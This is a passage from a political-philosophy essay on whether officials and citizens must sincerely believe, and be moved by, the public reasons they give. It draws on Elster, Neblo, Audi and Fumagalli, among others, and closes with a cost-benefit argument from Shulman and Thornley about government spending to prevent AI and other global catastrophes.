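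Wong's requirement also does less than he supposes to make officials believe what they say. He writes that it would require elites to offer reasons they truly believe to be justified. Yet he defines accessibility by shared standards, and he says in a note that accessibility, rather than sincerity, should matter in Quong's principle. An official can offer a consideration that everyone can assess while privately thinking that other considerations outweigh it. Wong's definition allows this, whereas a requirement of belief would rule it out and Carey's declaration would at least oblige the official to admit it.

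The two proposals therefore guard against different faults, and both could apply to the same official. She would owe citizens accessible reasons because she holds their power in trust, and an honest account of what she thinks of those reasons because they will rely on what she says. The councillor with the house by the bypass would fail the first duty, and an official who gave a respectable argument she secretly thought inadequate would fail the second.

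### Whether citizens owe less

Wong leaves open whether ordinary citizens must also give accessible reasons. He lists the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the political theorist Cécile Laborde among those who argue that citizens should be exempt. There is a good case for an exemption. A woman who has always thought about right and wrong in religious terms may have no other way to say why a law troubles her. If she had to find a secular argument first, she might keep quiet, and her neighbours would not learn what she thinks.

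But on Rawls's view, citizens also hold political power together and should judge laws as if they were legislators. One vote rarely changes the outcome, but a majority can bind everyone else, and in a referendum the voters make the law themselves. A defender of the exemption can reply that each voter uses her own share of political power, whereas an official uses power that belongs to others, including people who may have voted against her.

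Influence and trusteeship are separate grounds for expecting more of officials, and they sometimes support different conclusions. The owner of a national newspaper may affect legislation far more than a junior civil servant does, so the owner should be under the stricter duty if the duty depends on influence. If it depends on trusteeship, the civil servant should be, because she is using power that the public has entrusted to her. Wong's main argument supports the stricter duty for the civil servant, although he mentions influence when he explains why he sets citizens aside.

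People exempted from giving accessible reasons would still have to be honest. Under Carey's principle, a voter may tell her neighbours that she opposes a casino because gambling is a sin, provided she says whether she thinks this is a public reason sufficient to justify a ban. She may not tell them that the traffic alone would justify a ban unless she believes it would.

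## The case against requiring sincerity

Carey lets people argue from reasons they reject, provided they say so. Some writers think even this asks too much. Hypocrites still have to find arguments that other people can accept, which may improve their conduct whatever they privately think. Demanding sincerity might also do more harm than the insincerity it prevents.

### Hypocrisy as a restraint

The social theorist Jon Elster writes of the civilizing force of hypocrisy. People pursuing their own interests often try to present their demands as matters of principle, so they have to hide those interests behind an equivalent impartial argument. Similarly, they replace threats with warnings. A union leader who could threaten a strike instead says that his members are angry and he may be unable to hold them back.

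Replacing a selfish reason with a public one can change what a speaker gets. Suppose the director of a chemical company wants a subsidy. She can't easily tell parliament that her company just wants money, so she argues that the state should help firms that have cut their emissions. Two rival firms have also cut theirs, so the principle covers them too. If she asks for a clause that excludes them, her motive will be obvious. Parliament ends up with a fairer law than she wanted, even though she has never cared about emissions.

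In *Motive Matters*, the political scientist Michael Neblo describes, and then attacks, a wider liberal hope that a policy is justified if it survives free and fair public debate, so nobody has to examine anyone's motives. He quotes Judith Shklar's remark that hypocrisy is "one of the few vices to bolster liberal democracy". This view would be convenient, because a state can make people give public arguments but cannot make them believe what they say.

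Daniel Naurin (2007), in *Backstage behaviour?*, compares two predictions about how an audience affects political behaviour. Deliberative theorists expect it to make people argue about the public good instead of bargaining for themselves. Negotiation theorists warn that it may hinder problem-solving and drive groups further apart. To test the deliberative prediction, Naurin chose business lobbyists, presumably the most market-minded people in politics. He put scenarios to lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm and compared their answers with a sample of previously confidential lobbying letters. He concluded that theorists had overrated the benefits of publicity, but that lobbyists have to adapt to the norms of the forum even in private.

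If lobbyists have to respect those norms in private letters, a public audience cannot be the only thing that restrains them. The person reading the letter may matter more, since an official who wants to help a company needs an argument she can defend to her colleagues. This partly supports Elster, because it suggests that hypocrites face some pressure even in private. But the hypocrisy argument works only if that pressure also affects what lobbyists obtain, and a lobbyist can satisfy the norms by describing the same subsidy in better language.

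An audience can also make discussion worse. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys uses the Belgian state reform of 2010–2011 to examine the complaint that publicity obscures information, encourages speakers to play to the crowd, and replaces open discussion with conformity or bargaining. He still thinks the deliberative ideal justifies publicity. If he is right, the case for publicity cannot rest only on the claim that it improves people's arguments.

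### Why the restraint may be weak

Neblo objects that there are usually more reasons for policies than there are policies. Suppose a legislature is choosing between two bills, each with five arguments for it, and public reason rules out two of the arguments for each bill. Legislators who supported a bill because of a forbidden argument can now cite one of the three that remain, so the debate sounds better but the votes stay the same.

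The chemical company's director could not find a principle that covered her firm alone, but Neblo thinks people usually can. He gives the example of a farmer who opposes many federal programmes, saying the government should not try to manage the economy, yet supports the ethanol subsidy he receives, saying the environment is too important to leave to the market. The farmer has not strictly contradicted himself, and unless critics may question his sincerity, he can always insist that this case is different. Neblo also cites the political psychologist Kathleen McGraw, who found that people are bad at detecting deception and that politicians rarely accuse one another of lying. Hypocrites therefore have less to fear from an audience than Elster's argument suggests.

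Neblo's main historical case is an Alabama law that took the vote away from people convicted of certain crimes. Delegates to the state's 1901 constitutional convention said openly that they wanted to establish white supremacy. The United States Supreme Court struck the law down in 1985. According to Neblo, the legislature then debated similar measures, this time giving only publicly acceptable reasons, and more people permanently lost the vote.

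Harsher drug laws account for part of that increase, as he acknowledges, and he cannot prove what the later legislators wanted. But the case shows that a legislature can replace its reasons and keep much the same law. It also suggests a drawback of hypocrisy that Elster's argument leaves out. The delegates of 1901 spoke frankly, which gave the court evidence of their purpose, but legislators who have learned to say only acceptable things leave courts and critics much less evidence.

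Neblo thinks most of Rawls's statements about civility require only a weak form of sincerity. A speaker must believe that her reasons do not depend on a comprehensive doctrine, that others would recognise this, and that someone could reasonably give them significant weight. She need not find them convincing herself. Neblo concludes that a majority could then impose its will through "polite lies", which he considers gratuitously disrespectful. Each group would also be better off secretly abandoning public reason while everyone else kept to it, so the practice would tend to decay.

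Hypocrisy restrains people most when the principle they adopt commits them to something others can check. If the AI official says that her tests protect the public from hackers, she will find it hard to object when parliament asks her to test models for hacking skills. The public gains that protection even if she doesn't care about it. But her speech does little to limit the parts of the rule that serve her other purpose.

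### Judging speakers by their sincerity

Kang (2003), in *The Case for Insincerity*, asks whether religious people may defend laws with secular reasons they do not sincerely accept as consistent with their religion. Several prominent liberals had said no. Kent Greenawalt called the practice deceitful, and Robert Audi called it manipulative. Kang finds two objections behind these complaints. The first is that insincerity leads to alienation or civil strife, and the second is that it is unfair because people are entitled to a rational justification for the laws they live under. He shares both concerns but argues that sincerity is at best irrelevant to meeting them and at worst harmful. He thinks these liberals expect too much civic virtue and forget that some worldviews are incompatible and resist open discussion.

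Kang has a point about frankness. Two groups on a town council might work together well on a new hospital while each privately believes the other is damned, and a full exchange of views would not help the hospital. But they need only tact to avoid the quarrel, since each group can keep quiet about damnation and give a reason for the hospital that it believes. Kang's argument is harder to answer when a believer accepts no secular reason for a law at all, because the only argument he can sincerely give may start a fight. Yet the believer's opponents also have the most cause to complain of insincerity in this case, because he himself thinks nobody has given them a good reason to obey.

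Markovits (2006), in *The Trouble with Being Earnest*, is more concerned with listeners. She begins with the Straight Talk Express, Senator John McCain's bus in his 2000 campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Many Americans admired him as a plain speaker, and Markovits thinks such admiration can be dangerous. She draws on Jürgen Habermas's account of communication, in which a speaker implicitly claims that her statement is true, that it fits shared norms, and that she means it. Citizens cannot check most facts about a complicated issue for themselves, so they tend to believe whoever seems sincere and to assume that a frank speaker knows the subject.

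Plain speech takes practice like any other style, and a deceiver can learn it. Machiavelli told the Medici that he had left rhetorical ornament out of *The Prince*, a book that advises rulers to appear artless while they deceive. Audiences may also dismiss people who joke, tell stories or sound angry, and according to Markovits, such speakers have more often belonged to marginalised groups.

Markovits also thinks the ideal of sincerity makes people's minds seem simpler than they are. Someone may support an environmental regulation both because it is right and because a relative will make money from it. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom Markovits follows here, thought that people's motives are largely hidden even from themselves, and that the hunt for hypocrites during the French Revolution helped produce the Terror. Markovits thinks citizens should compare a speaker's words with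 the facts, her earlier statements and her actions, rather than try to judge her inner life.

This is good advice for listeners, but it does not release speakers from a duty to be sincere. The official in Case 4 needs no deep self-knowledge to know that she thinks the tests would stop no attacks. A duty can also bind someone when nobody else can check that she has fulfilled it, as a juror's duty to decide on the evidence does. And if citizens have to rely on experts, as Markovits says, they badly need those experts to believe what they tell them. Markovits's advice to look at the facts is of little use when only the ministry has seen the test results.

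### Answering for what one says

In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman values sincerity but thinks people who complain about politicians often want discursive integrity instead. Expressive sincerity means thinking what one says. Discursive integrity means taking responsibility for what one says, by defending a claim when others disagree or modifying it if one can't. A man who meets every objection with "well, it's just my opinion" may be sincere, but he lacks discursive integrity. Chrisman also knows philosophers who will defend a claim at length without convincing him that they believe it.

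He traces the two ideals to different accounts of language. John Locke thought that words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind, so the basic fault seems to be saying something that doesn't match what one thinks. Charles Sanders Peirce compared an assertion to an act that makes the speaker liable to a penalty if what she says is false. On that account, the basic fault is failing to answer for what she said.

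Chrisman gives three arguments for paying more attention to discursive integrity:

- **Majority rule.** Deliberative democrats think a minority has reason to accept a decision when the majority has defended its view and considered objections. Merely stating a sincere opinion doesn't achieve this.
- **Self-knowledge.** People may not know what they think about a complex issue. Someone who says that eating meat causes cruelty, and goes on eating it, may have no settled belief to be sincere about. She can still offer reasons and respond to criticism.
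- **Testimony.** People can usually take someone's word for an ordinary fact. On a disputed policy they need to hear the reasons, because someone equally sincere will say the opposite.

He applies this to an official who justifies the use of force on grounds she doesn't believe but knows will convince the people affected. He says that her insincerity may be wrong, but that good reasons may still support her claims and discussing them may lead to a better decision. Golding made a similar point about judges.

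Whether such an official has discursive integrity depends on what she would do if she lost the argument. Suppose a critic proves that the AI tests would stop no attacks. If the official then withdraws the rule, she has taken responsibility for her argument even though she never believed it. If she keeps the rule and looks for another argument, she was only pretending to debate, because the result had no effect on her decision. An official with a hidden reason for the rule has a strong incentive to keep it and look for another argument. Chrisman mentions a related worry from the philosopher Mark Lance, who imagines a politician good at justifying and retracting claims but who doesn't act on them because he doesn't believe them. Sincerity matters to discursive integrity partly because a speaker who believes her argument has a reason to change course when it fails.

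Chrisman suggests that people should debate the rules of political debate more openly. His model is the online forum r/changemyview, where anyone replying directly to a post must challenge some part of it, and users acknowledge the replies that changed their minds. People post there because they accept that they may be wrong, but a minister with a bill before parliament usually wants to win.

### Zoffoli's argument from the theory of knowledge

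Enrico Zoffoli, writing in the collection edited by Baiasu and Loriaux, criticises Quong's principle of justificatory sincerity in particular. He agrees that it counts against the convergence view, but thinks it does so at the cost of public justification itself. His argument runs as follows:

1. Sincerity concerns what people actually believe, and not what they ought to believe. A theory that insists on sincerity should therefore set aside as few of their actual beliefs as possible.
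2. Many reasonable citizens believe that other people's doctrines are unjustified, and Quong will not use Gaus's theory of knowledge to overrule them, because reasonable people disagree about such theories.
3. Quong must then do without every theory of knowledge, and not only Gaus's.
4. But he needs one to explain what a shareable reason is. He does not mean a reason that everybody actually accepts, since some people are stubborn or confused. He means one that they *could* accept, and he cannot specify the conditions without saying when a belief is justified.

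Zoffoli considers several replies Quong could make. Quong might rely on common sense, which reasonable people already share, but common sense is full of fallacies, and its popularity does not make it sound. If a theory of justification is correct only because citizens are justified in accepting it, Quong needs a second theory to explain why they are justified, then a third, and so on.

Quong might instead count a reason as public only if every reasonable theory of knowledge does. Which reasons count would then depend partly on bad theories, and partly on the views of Gaus's followers, who may insist that public reasons alone are not enough to justify a law to them. Finally, Quong might require only that beliefs be reasonable, meaning that a reasonable person reached them in a fairly consistent way. He admits that such beliefs may be unjustified, so a law could rest on reasons that give nobody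 adequate grounds for belief. Zoffoli concludes that sincerity is a virtue in people who deliberate but should not be a strict requirement.

Zoffoli has found a serious problem for Quong, but it comes mainly from Quong's neutrality about knowledge. In the first step of his argument, Zoffoli treats a duty on speakers as if it settled how theorists should describe listeners. A doctor can sincerely tell a smoker that he has good reason to stop, even if the smoker denies it and they have different ideas about evidence. Similarly, an official can sincerely believe that the public has sufficient reason to accept a rule, judging by the standards she thinks correct. Schwartzman's principle requires only this, so Zoffoli's argument does not refute it.

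Quong could keep his principle by giving up neutrality, but that would weaken his case against convergence. If Alf may use his own theory of knowledge, he might conclude that Betty's philosophy is well founded even though it is false.

### Deceiving people for their own good

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and some of them defend secrecy. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an action may be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. For example, an examiner who quietly passes one desperate student may do good, but if people heard of it, they would stop trusting the exam results. Sidgwick accepted that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended him in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They hold that someone can have good reason to accept consequentialism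 while disapproving of some of its implications.

Suppose in Case 4, parliament has an 80 per cent chance of passing the official's rule if she gives the security reason, and a 40 per cent chance if she admits her fear of catastrophe. By her own estimates the rule is worth 40, the benefit of 50 minus the cost of 10. Lying has an expected value of 32 and honesty 16, before counting the risk of exposure. If exposure would do 100 worth of damage to trust, she should lie as long as the chance of exposure is below 16 per cent. She wants the rule, so she will be tempted to estimate the chance at 10 per cent, and she can't ask outsiders to check her estimate without telling them the secret.

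A careful consequentialist might conclude that officials should almost never trust such calculations, but he would still have to say that she would be right to lie if hers were correct. Her lie would still fail Kant's publicity test, because if officials announced that they would lie whenever the stakes were high enough, nobody would believe them when the stakes were high. But passing the test does not prove that an action is right. In the same collection, Doron Navot points out that politicians can sometimes be corrupt openly, because people may misunderstand a complicated law or become used to mistreatment.

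In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls describes a just society as one whose citizens all accept the same principles of justice, and each knows that the others do. This publicity condition rules out any principle that works only while most people are unaware of it. Sidgwick could reply that such a principle may still be true. Rawls's condition concerns which principles people can use together to settle their claims, so it does not by itself show that one secret lie is wrong.

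Bernard Williams attacked Sidgwick's view as "Government House" utilitarianism, a reference to colonial governors who ran a society by principles they kept from its members. In *Legitimacy beyond Consent*, Levitov (2010) builds on this criticism to argue that rulers who deceive people for the people's own good still bypass their capacity to judge, so the justification the rulers offer does not make their power legitimate. Levitov also takes from Williams the idea that institutions should not depend on people misunderstanding how they work. The rule in Case 4 depends on such a misunderstanding. Under another of Williams's tests, people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. A ministry that used its control over information to make the public afraid of hackers could not cite that fear as support.

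None of these replies would persuade consequentialists, who think that only results matter. They will say that Levitov assumes the point at issue, since he treats bypassing people's judgement as wrong whatever its results. But they cannot claim that public reason permits the lie, because they have given up the requirement that officials offer people a justification in good faith. The conflict may also be rarer than it looks. Levitov notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit thought consequentialist theories were unlikely to require this kind of secrecy in practice.

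### A false premise for a true conclusion

Glen Newey, another contributor to the collection edited by Baiasu and Loriaux, makes a distinction that might help a well-meaning deceiver who is not a consequentialist. He is usually strict about evasive politicians and doubts that misleading people is any better than lying to them. He judges what a speaker intends her listeners to believe by asking what a reasonable and fully informed observer would think she was inviting them to believe.

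Newey's example comes from 2003, when the British Ministry of Defence prepared answers for journalists about the source of a BBC report on Iraq's weapons. If asked whether the prime minister's office had been involved in an announcement about the source, the ministry would answer that it had made the decision to issue a statement. A reasonable person would take this to mean no, but Newey cites evidence to a later public inquiry that the office had been involved.

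Newey judges deception by the final belief the speaker is aiming at. Iago deceives Othello when he truthfully reminds him that Desdemona deceived her father, because he does it to make Othello believe something false about her. Augustine described the reverse, in which a speaker uses a premise she thinks false to bring someone to a belief she thinks true. Newey considers it too demanding to call this illicit deception. Suppose a mountain guide knows the snow above a path is unstable. His clients laugh at avalanches but are afraid of wolves, so he tells them there are wolves. They conclude, correctly, that they should stay off the path.

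In Case 4 the official resembles the guide. She thinks it false that the tests would stop cyberattacks, but true that the state should require them. If the second belief is the final one, Newey's account seems to excuse her. It would also excuse many political lies, because politicians who lie for a policy often believe the policy is right. The account also fits badly with his own explanation that deception is wrong because the deceiver makes another person's agency a mere means to her ends. The guide does this when he invents the wolves, however good his reasons. Newey allows that people might agree to some deception in politics, but the official's audience has not agreed to hers.

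People are also more likely to abandon a true conclusion if they hold it for a false reason. If the clients hear that hunters have shot the wolves, they will take the path. Voters who think the testing rule exists to stop hackers will judge it by the number of attacks. They may repeal it when attacks become rare, or cut the tests that have nothing to do with hacking. Newey himself asks how people can judge whether a lie serves the public interest when politicians have kept the truth from them.

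## Whether the stated reason must also be the motive

The mountain guide who warns his clients about wolves gives a reason he knows is false. But someone can also hide a motive while believing everything she says. Suppose a councillor thinks a new library is well worth its cost because the town's children have nowhere to read. She tells the council about the children, but she votes for the library because her brother owns the firm that would build it. She believes her argument, but many of her neighbours would call her a fraud if they learned her motive.

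Covert justification, defending a rule with one reason while withholding one's main reason for supporting it, often takes this form. If sincerity requires only belief, as Schwartzman holds, the councillor and the AI official in Case 2 are both sincere. If the stated reason must also motivate the speaker, both are insincere, even though they believe what they said.

### Audi's two principles

The philosopher Robert Audi developed the most systematic version of the motive requirement while writing about religion and politics. Audi, in *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society* (1993), sets out two principles for anyone who advocates or supports a law that restricts people's conduct:

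1. Under the principle of secular rationale, she should have, and be willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for the law.
2. Under the principle of secular motivation, an adequate secular reason should also be enough to move her.

A reason is secular if its force does not depend on God's existence, theology or religious authority. Audi writes in *Religious Values, Political Action, and Civic Discourse* (2000) that a secular reason is enough to move someone only if it explains what she does and she would still do it if her other reasons disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

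One of Audi's examples is a parent who campaigns for school vouchers, arguing that parents should be free to choose any academically adequate school, including a religious one. That argument is secular, but if her only aim is to make her children more devout, Audi says, she shows religious virtue and not civic virtue. She would satisfy his second principle if her belief in parental choice were enough by itself to make her campaign, even if her faith moved her more strongly.

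Both duties are prima facie, so other considerations can override them. For example, a voter need not give her reasons if people would harm her for supporting a candidate. That exception excuses silence, but it does not obviously excuse giving a substitute reason. Audi also expects anyone who claims an exception to show that it applies.

Anderson (2006) explains in *The Paradox of Public Secularism* that the second principle stops people from using a secular justification they don't endorse as a "screen" for a religious aim. Audi imagines a group that wants compulsory circumcision on religious grounds and quotes statistics about cervical cancer that its members find unconvincing. A requirement to believe the reasons one gives would already forbid this. The second principle adds to that requirement only if the members find the statistics convincing but would never have acted on them.

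Audi defends the extra demand by asking, "Why should others be moved if I am not?" (quoted by Zoffoli in the collection edited by Baiasu and Loriaux). That is reasonable to ask of a salesman who praises a car's brakes but won't let his own children ride in it, because his conduct suggests he doesn't believe what he says.

But there are innocent explanations too. A legislator may agree that fifty bills are worth passing and have time to work on three. The merits of all fifty cannot explain why she picks those three, and her choice may come from her faith or from a childhood illness. Audi accepts this in an earlier article quoted by Fumagalli (2022) in *A more liberal public reason liberalism*. He lets religious reasons decide which issues a person concentrates on, provided that secular reasons are enough when she has to justify a position. So what matters is whether the legislator would have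 supported the bill if somebody else had taken it up, not whether she would have taken it up without her faith. The description of Case 2 doesn't say whether the official would have supported the measure in that situation, only that the official would have spent the year on something else.

Audi doesn't require a speaker to be motivated by every reason she mentions, either. She may point out that a listener's own religion supports her conclusion, which Audi calls "leveraging by reasons". He thinks she needs a sufficient secular basis of her own for doing this, and that she is probably being manipulative if she believes the listener's reason doesn't support the conclusion at all.

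Fear of an AI catastrophe is a secular reason by Audi's definition. An official motivated by that fear therefore does not violate his second principle, read literally, as long as the fear is an adequate reason for the rule. To criticise her for giving a different reason, one would have to change "secular" to "public" in the principle, or require that the reason she states be enough to motivate her.

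### Fumagalli's objections

Roberto Fumagalli, a philosopher who works within public reason liberalism, wants to abandon Audi's principle of secular motivation. His main objection is that whether a law is publicly justified depends on the reasons people offer for and against it, not on what moves them. He imagines a woman who advocates a 24-hour waiting period before non-urgent late abortions. She offers secular reasons, such as uncertainty about whether a fetus is a person, and believes they are sufficient, but her motive is religious. If the secular reasons are in fact sufficient, the waiting period is justified, yet under Audi's principle she should not advocate it.

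Fumagalli says that secular reasons don't move the woman in the example because she would support the waiting period on religious grounds even if the secular case failed. That shows only that her religious reason is enough by itself to move her. Audi asks whether her secular reason is enough by itself, and both reasons could be. To support the objection, the example needs a small change so that, without her religion, the woman would agree that the waiting period was justified but do nothing to support it.

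Even then, Audi can accept much of what Fumagalli says. Audi presents his principles as ideals of civic virtue, and he grants that people are within their rights to advocate a coercive law without a secular motive. Like Kant, he distinguishes acting from virtue from acting merely in conformity with it, as a shopkeeper does when she gives correct change only because she fears inspectors. But under Audi's principle, people who lack a secular motive should also abstain, and the objection has force against this requirement. If a law is justified and one vote would decide it, a voter who abstains because of her motives deprives everyone of a justified law. Audi would have to say that her duty to abstain is only prima facie and that something overrides it.

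Fumagalli also objects that the principle demands too much self-knowledge. People have many motives and often can't tell which would be enough to move them on its own. He fears that requiring them to find out would alienate citizens who otherwise support public reason. Audi asks only that they try. When religious reasons are involved, a citizen should list her main reasons, ask whether each would persuade her by itself, and decide how much effort the matter deserves. People who disagree with her will help by asking awkward questions. If she makes an honest mistake, she has at least a partial excuse. Fumagalli replies that trying is praiseworthy but people cannot be expected to succeed reliably. Audi doesn't expect that, so the objection works better against a stricter rule than his. It also counts against using the principle to accuse others, because an accuser usually knows even less about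 their motives than they do.

His remaining objection is to the word "secular". Everyone can assess some religious reasons. Many secular reasons, such as theories of what makes a life good, are as disputed as any creed. Anderson adds that what counts as secular depends on which religions one has in mind. Most people think the medical case for treating a sick child is neutral on religion, but Christian Scientists believe that matter and disease are ultimately unreal. The objection is a serious problem for Audi's wording, but it doesn't affect the motive requirement itself, because a defender could require speakers to be motivated by a public reason, whether or not it was secular.

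### Manipulation, respect and two other defences

Audi thinks it seems manipulative to give others reasons that don't move me in order to get them to do what I want. Fumagalli answers by changing the example of the woman who wants the waiting period. She now says openly that her motives are religious, and promises that if critics refute her secular reasons, she will either find others or stop advocating the law. Nobody could fairly call her insincere, but her justification is no longer covert. The example shows that a gap between motive and argument can be harmless when the speaker reveals it and lets her critics hold her to the argument, but it is little help in judging a speaker who does neither.

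Fumagalli also argues against making such openness compulsory. He says few people expect others to describe their motives reliably, so a lack of candour seldom destroys trust. This is more plausible for neighbours arguing over a fence than for an official explaining a rule she wrote. He adds that a duty to reveal motives would tempt people to misdescribe them, but almost any duty of disclosure creates a similar temptation. A duty to declare one's income, for example, tempts people to lie about it.

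Audi also appeals to respect. In his view, a speaker who wins people over with reasons that don't motivate her pacifies them instead of treating them as partners. Fumagalli replies that people often choose such reasons out of respect, to avoid a needless quarrel. Whether it is respectful for a speaker to withhold her own reason largely depends on why she does it. It is a courtesy if she wants to spare her listeners a sermon, but not if she fears that her real reason would not hold up under their questions.

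The other two defences are weaker. Audi says that agreement is unstable when a speaker wins it with reasons that don't move her. Fumagalli answers that stability depends mainly on how good the reasons are, and that conflicts over reasons nobody feels strongly about are often easier to settle. The defence from fairness, which supports only the first principle, holds that religious reasons for coercion are unfair to other citizens. Fumagalli replies that excluding religious reasons while admitting anti-religious ones would be unfair too. He finds a version that admits only religiously neutral reasons more plausible, but in many cases he prefers a rule that excludes no reason merely for its relation to religion.

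### When a motive changes the outcome

*Why Adequate Secular Motivation Matters* (2018) agrees that Audi fails to justify his second principle, because most of his argument supports only the first. But it defends a restricted version, arguing that religious motives might lead to majority decisions that are not neutral. Suppose 60 of the 100 members of a parliament belong to the same church, and every year the parliament chooses between two school budgets that each have a respectable secular case. If the 60 always choose the budget their church prefers, their church's preference will determine every budget, even though they can give an adequate secular reason each time.

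Neblo worries about the same kind of result in *Motive Matters*. He discusses a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. Neblo says his political objection is to the dislike's effect on the man's position, not to the dislike itself. He also says that a motive doesn't make someone insincere by being ugly, so a kindly religious conviction that changed a person's position would raise the same problem.

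Neblo therefore proposes a strong sincerity constraint: a person must follow the judgement she would reach if she set aside her comprehensive doctrine. Suppose that, on public reasons alone, she rates one housing plan at 8 and another at 6, and her religion adds 5 to the second. She prefers the second plan overall, by 11 to 8, and can defend it with the public reasons that earned it a 6. Neblo still requires her to support the first.

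This constraint applies to how the councillor judges the plans, not to what motivates her to campaign. A strict requirement of belief would give the same result, because a reason worth 6 is not sufficient when public reasons favour another plan. She would meet Neblo's constraint if she would have judged the library the best use of the money no matter who built it, though she might still fail Audi's test. Neblo's argument is therefore strong against people whose motives replace or distort their judgement, but it gives much less reason to condemn someone who would have reached the same judgement anyway.

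### Removing the hidden reason

Audi and Neblo both rely on a counterfactual test of whether the speaker would still back the law if her hidden reason disappeared. If the councillor would still have voted for the library had a stranger owned the building firm, the children's needs were enough to move her.

A critic could also ask whether she would stop supporting the library if her argument about the children failed. Someone with two sufficient reasons would fail this test despite passing the first. Philosophers call such a decision overdetermined, and Neblo exempts it from his criticism. He thinks a majority that is sincerely committed to acceptable arguments shows a kind of respect by stating only those, even if it also holds unacceptable views that support the same decision. That seems right as a judgement about sincerity, although the unstated views still go unexamined.

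Overdetermination also makes it hard to say which reason moved someone. A man who goes to concerts to please his wife might, if she lost interest, keep going for the music. The music then passes the test, even though it has nothing to do with why he goes now. Audi avoids this mistake by also requiring that the reason explain the action, but an observer may be unable to tell whether it does. Reasons can also be sufficient only in combination. If someone will campaign only when her reasons have a combined strength of 10, and her public and private reasons have a strength of 7 each, she fails the test even though her public reason is part of why she campaigns.

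People who apply the test to themselves may get the answer wrong. Neblo points out that people rationalise their motives half-consciously, so the person with the most to hide from herself may be the worst judge. Other people can look for real situations that resemble the imagined one. If the opponent of affirmative action says that only merit should count, they can ask whether he also objects when a college favours the children of former students. If he doesn't, that is evidence that he is insincere, but he may see a difference they have missed. Neblo also warns that accusations of insincerity can be insincere.

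Laws usually have many authors. Suppose a committee approves a bill by 6 votes to 3, but two of the six would have voted against it without a hidden motive. The bill would then have lost by 5 votes to 4. But if two of the three opponents would also have voted for it without their own hidden motives, the bill would still have passed by 6 to 3. Neblo limits his political argument to cases where the collective decision would have changed without the hidden motives, though he allows that moral judgements of individuals might be stricter.

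He requires each member of the winning side to be able to appeal sincerely to some decisive set of acceptable reasons, but the members don't have to agree on a reason. A committee's official statement can therefore give a reason that some of its members don't hold, and the committee as a whole may have no motive. A ministry has the same difficulty when one person drafts a rule, another writes the justification and a minister signs both.

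### Judging the speaker and judging the law

Neblo defends some criticism of motives by comparing it to criticism of ignorance. If an obviously uninformed man makes confident claims about nuclear reactor safety, it is fair to tell him that he doesn't know what he is talking about. His ignorance is a good reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't show that his claims are false. Likewise, exposing a hidden motive counts against the way a speaker takes up his position, but it doesn't make his argument any better or worse.

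Audi and Fumagalli disagree less than their dispute suggests, because Audi is talking about how we judge people and Fumagalli about what justifies a law. Audi writes that people judge one another more by the reasons for which they act than by the reasons for which they could have acted. Fumagalli says that insincerity would reflect on a citizen's character but would not directly affect whether her reasons justify the law. The town could keep its library because the children need it, and still punish the councillor for how she came to vote for it.

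Motives can still affect a law's standing indirectly. Because few political arguments are conclusive, Neblo thinks liberals must rely partly on the idea that democratic procedures help to identify the better reasons. Votes cast for hidden reasons are poor evidence of which reasons are better. Suppose a bill passes by 60 votes to 40, and all 60 supporters say its public justification convinced them. Someone who doubted that justification might reasonably reconsider. But if 30 of the supporters found it inadequate and voted for the bill on other grounds, while the 40 opponents voted on the merits, then 70 of the 100 legislators were unconvinced. The justification might still be sound, but the doubter should no longer treat the vote as evidence for it.

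## Whether fear of an AI catastrophe is a public reason

The AI official could avoid most suspicion about her motives by stating the reason that motivates her, which Rawls's proviso already allows. If existential concern is itself a public reason, she can also use it to justify the testing rule, and she has no grounds in public reason for replacing it with a security reason.

Existential concern about AI often combines three claims. The first is that advanced AI could kill people alive today or permanently take away their control over their own affairs. The second is that this is likely enough to act on. Many people with this concern also think preventing extinction has enormous extra value because of all the people who could live in the future. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, so each needs its own test.

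The claim about people now alive easily qualifies as a public reason, because nobody needs a comprehensive doctrine to think that a government should protect its citizens' lives. Permanent disempowerment is nearly as clear a case, since citizens who had lost control of their institutions to machines would no longer govern themselves as free equals, whatever their religion or philosophy. But this shows only that the harm would matter to everyone if it happened, which is also true of an alien invasion, something governments don't plan for.

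### What the deaths of living people can justify

Longtermists are particularly concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes. A well-known longtermist argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot base policy on this premise and do not need to.

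They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They then consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which would pay for vaccines, arms control, research on AI safety and much else. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Their calculation runs as follows:

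1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a global catastrophe would kill any given American with a probability of at least 5/9. The programme therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. American agencies value small reductions in risk by what people will pay for them, or by the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
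4. Cost-benefit analysis counts later benefits for less. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion becomes $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Most of these choices are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If the reduction is that large, each life is valued at the department's main figure of $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

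The figure of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the calculation. The defence offered for it is a thought experiment in which readers imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the available evidence, and are expected to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. The result depends on that judgement. If the real reduction were 0.05 percentage points, the cautious estimate of the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test.

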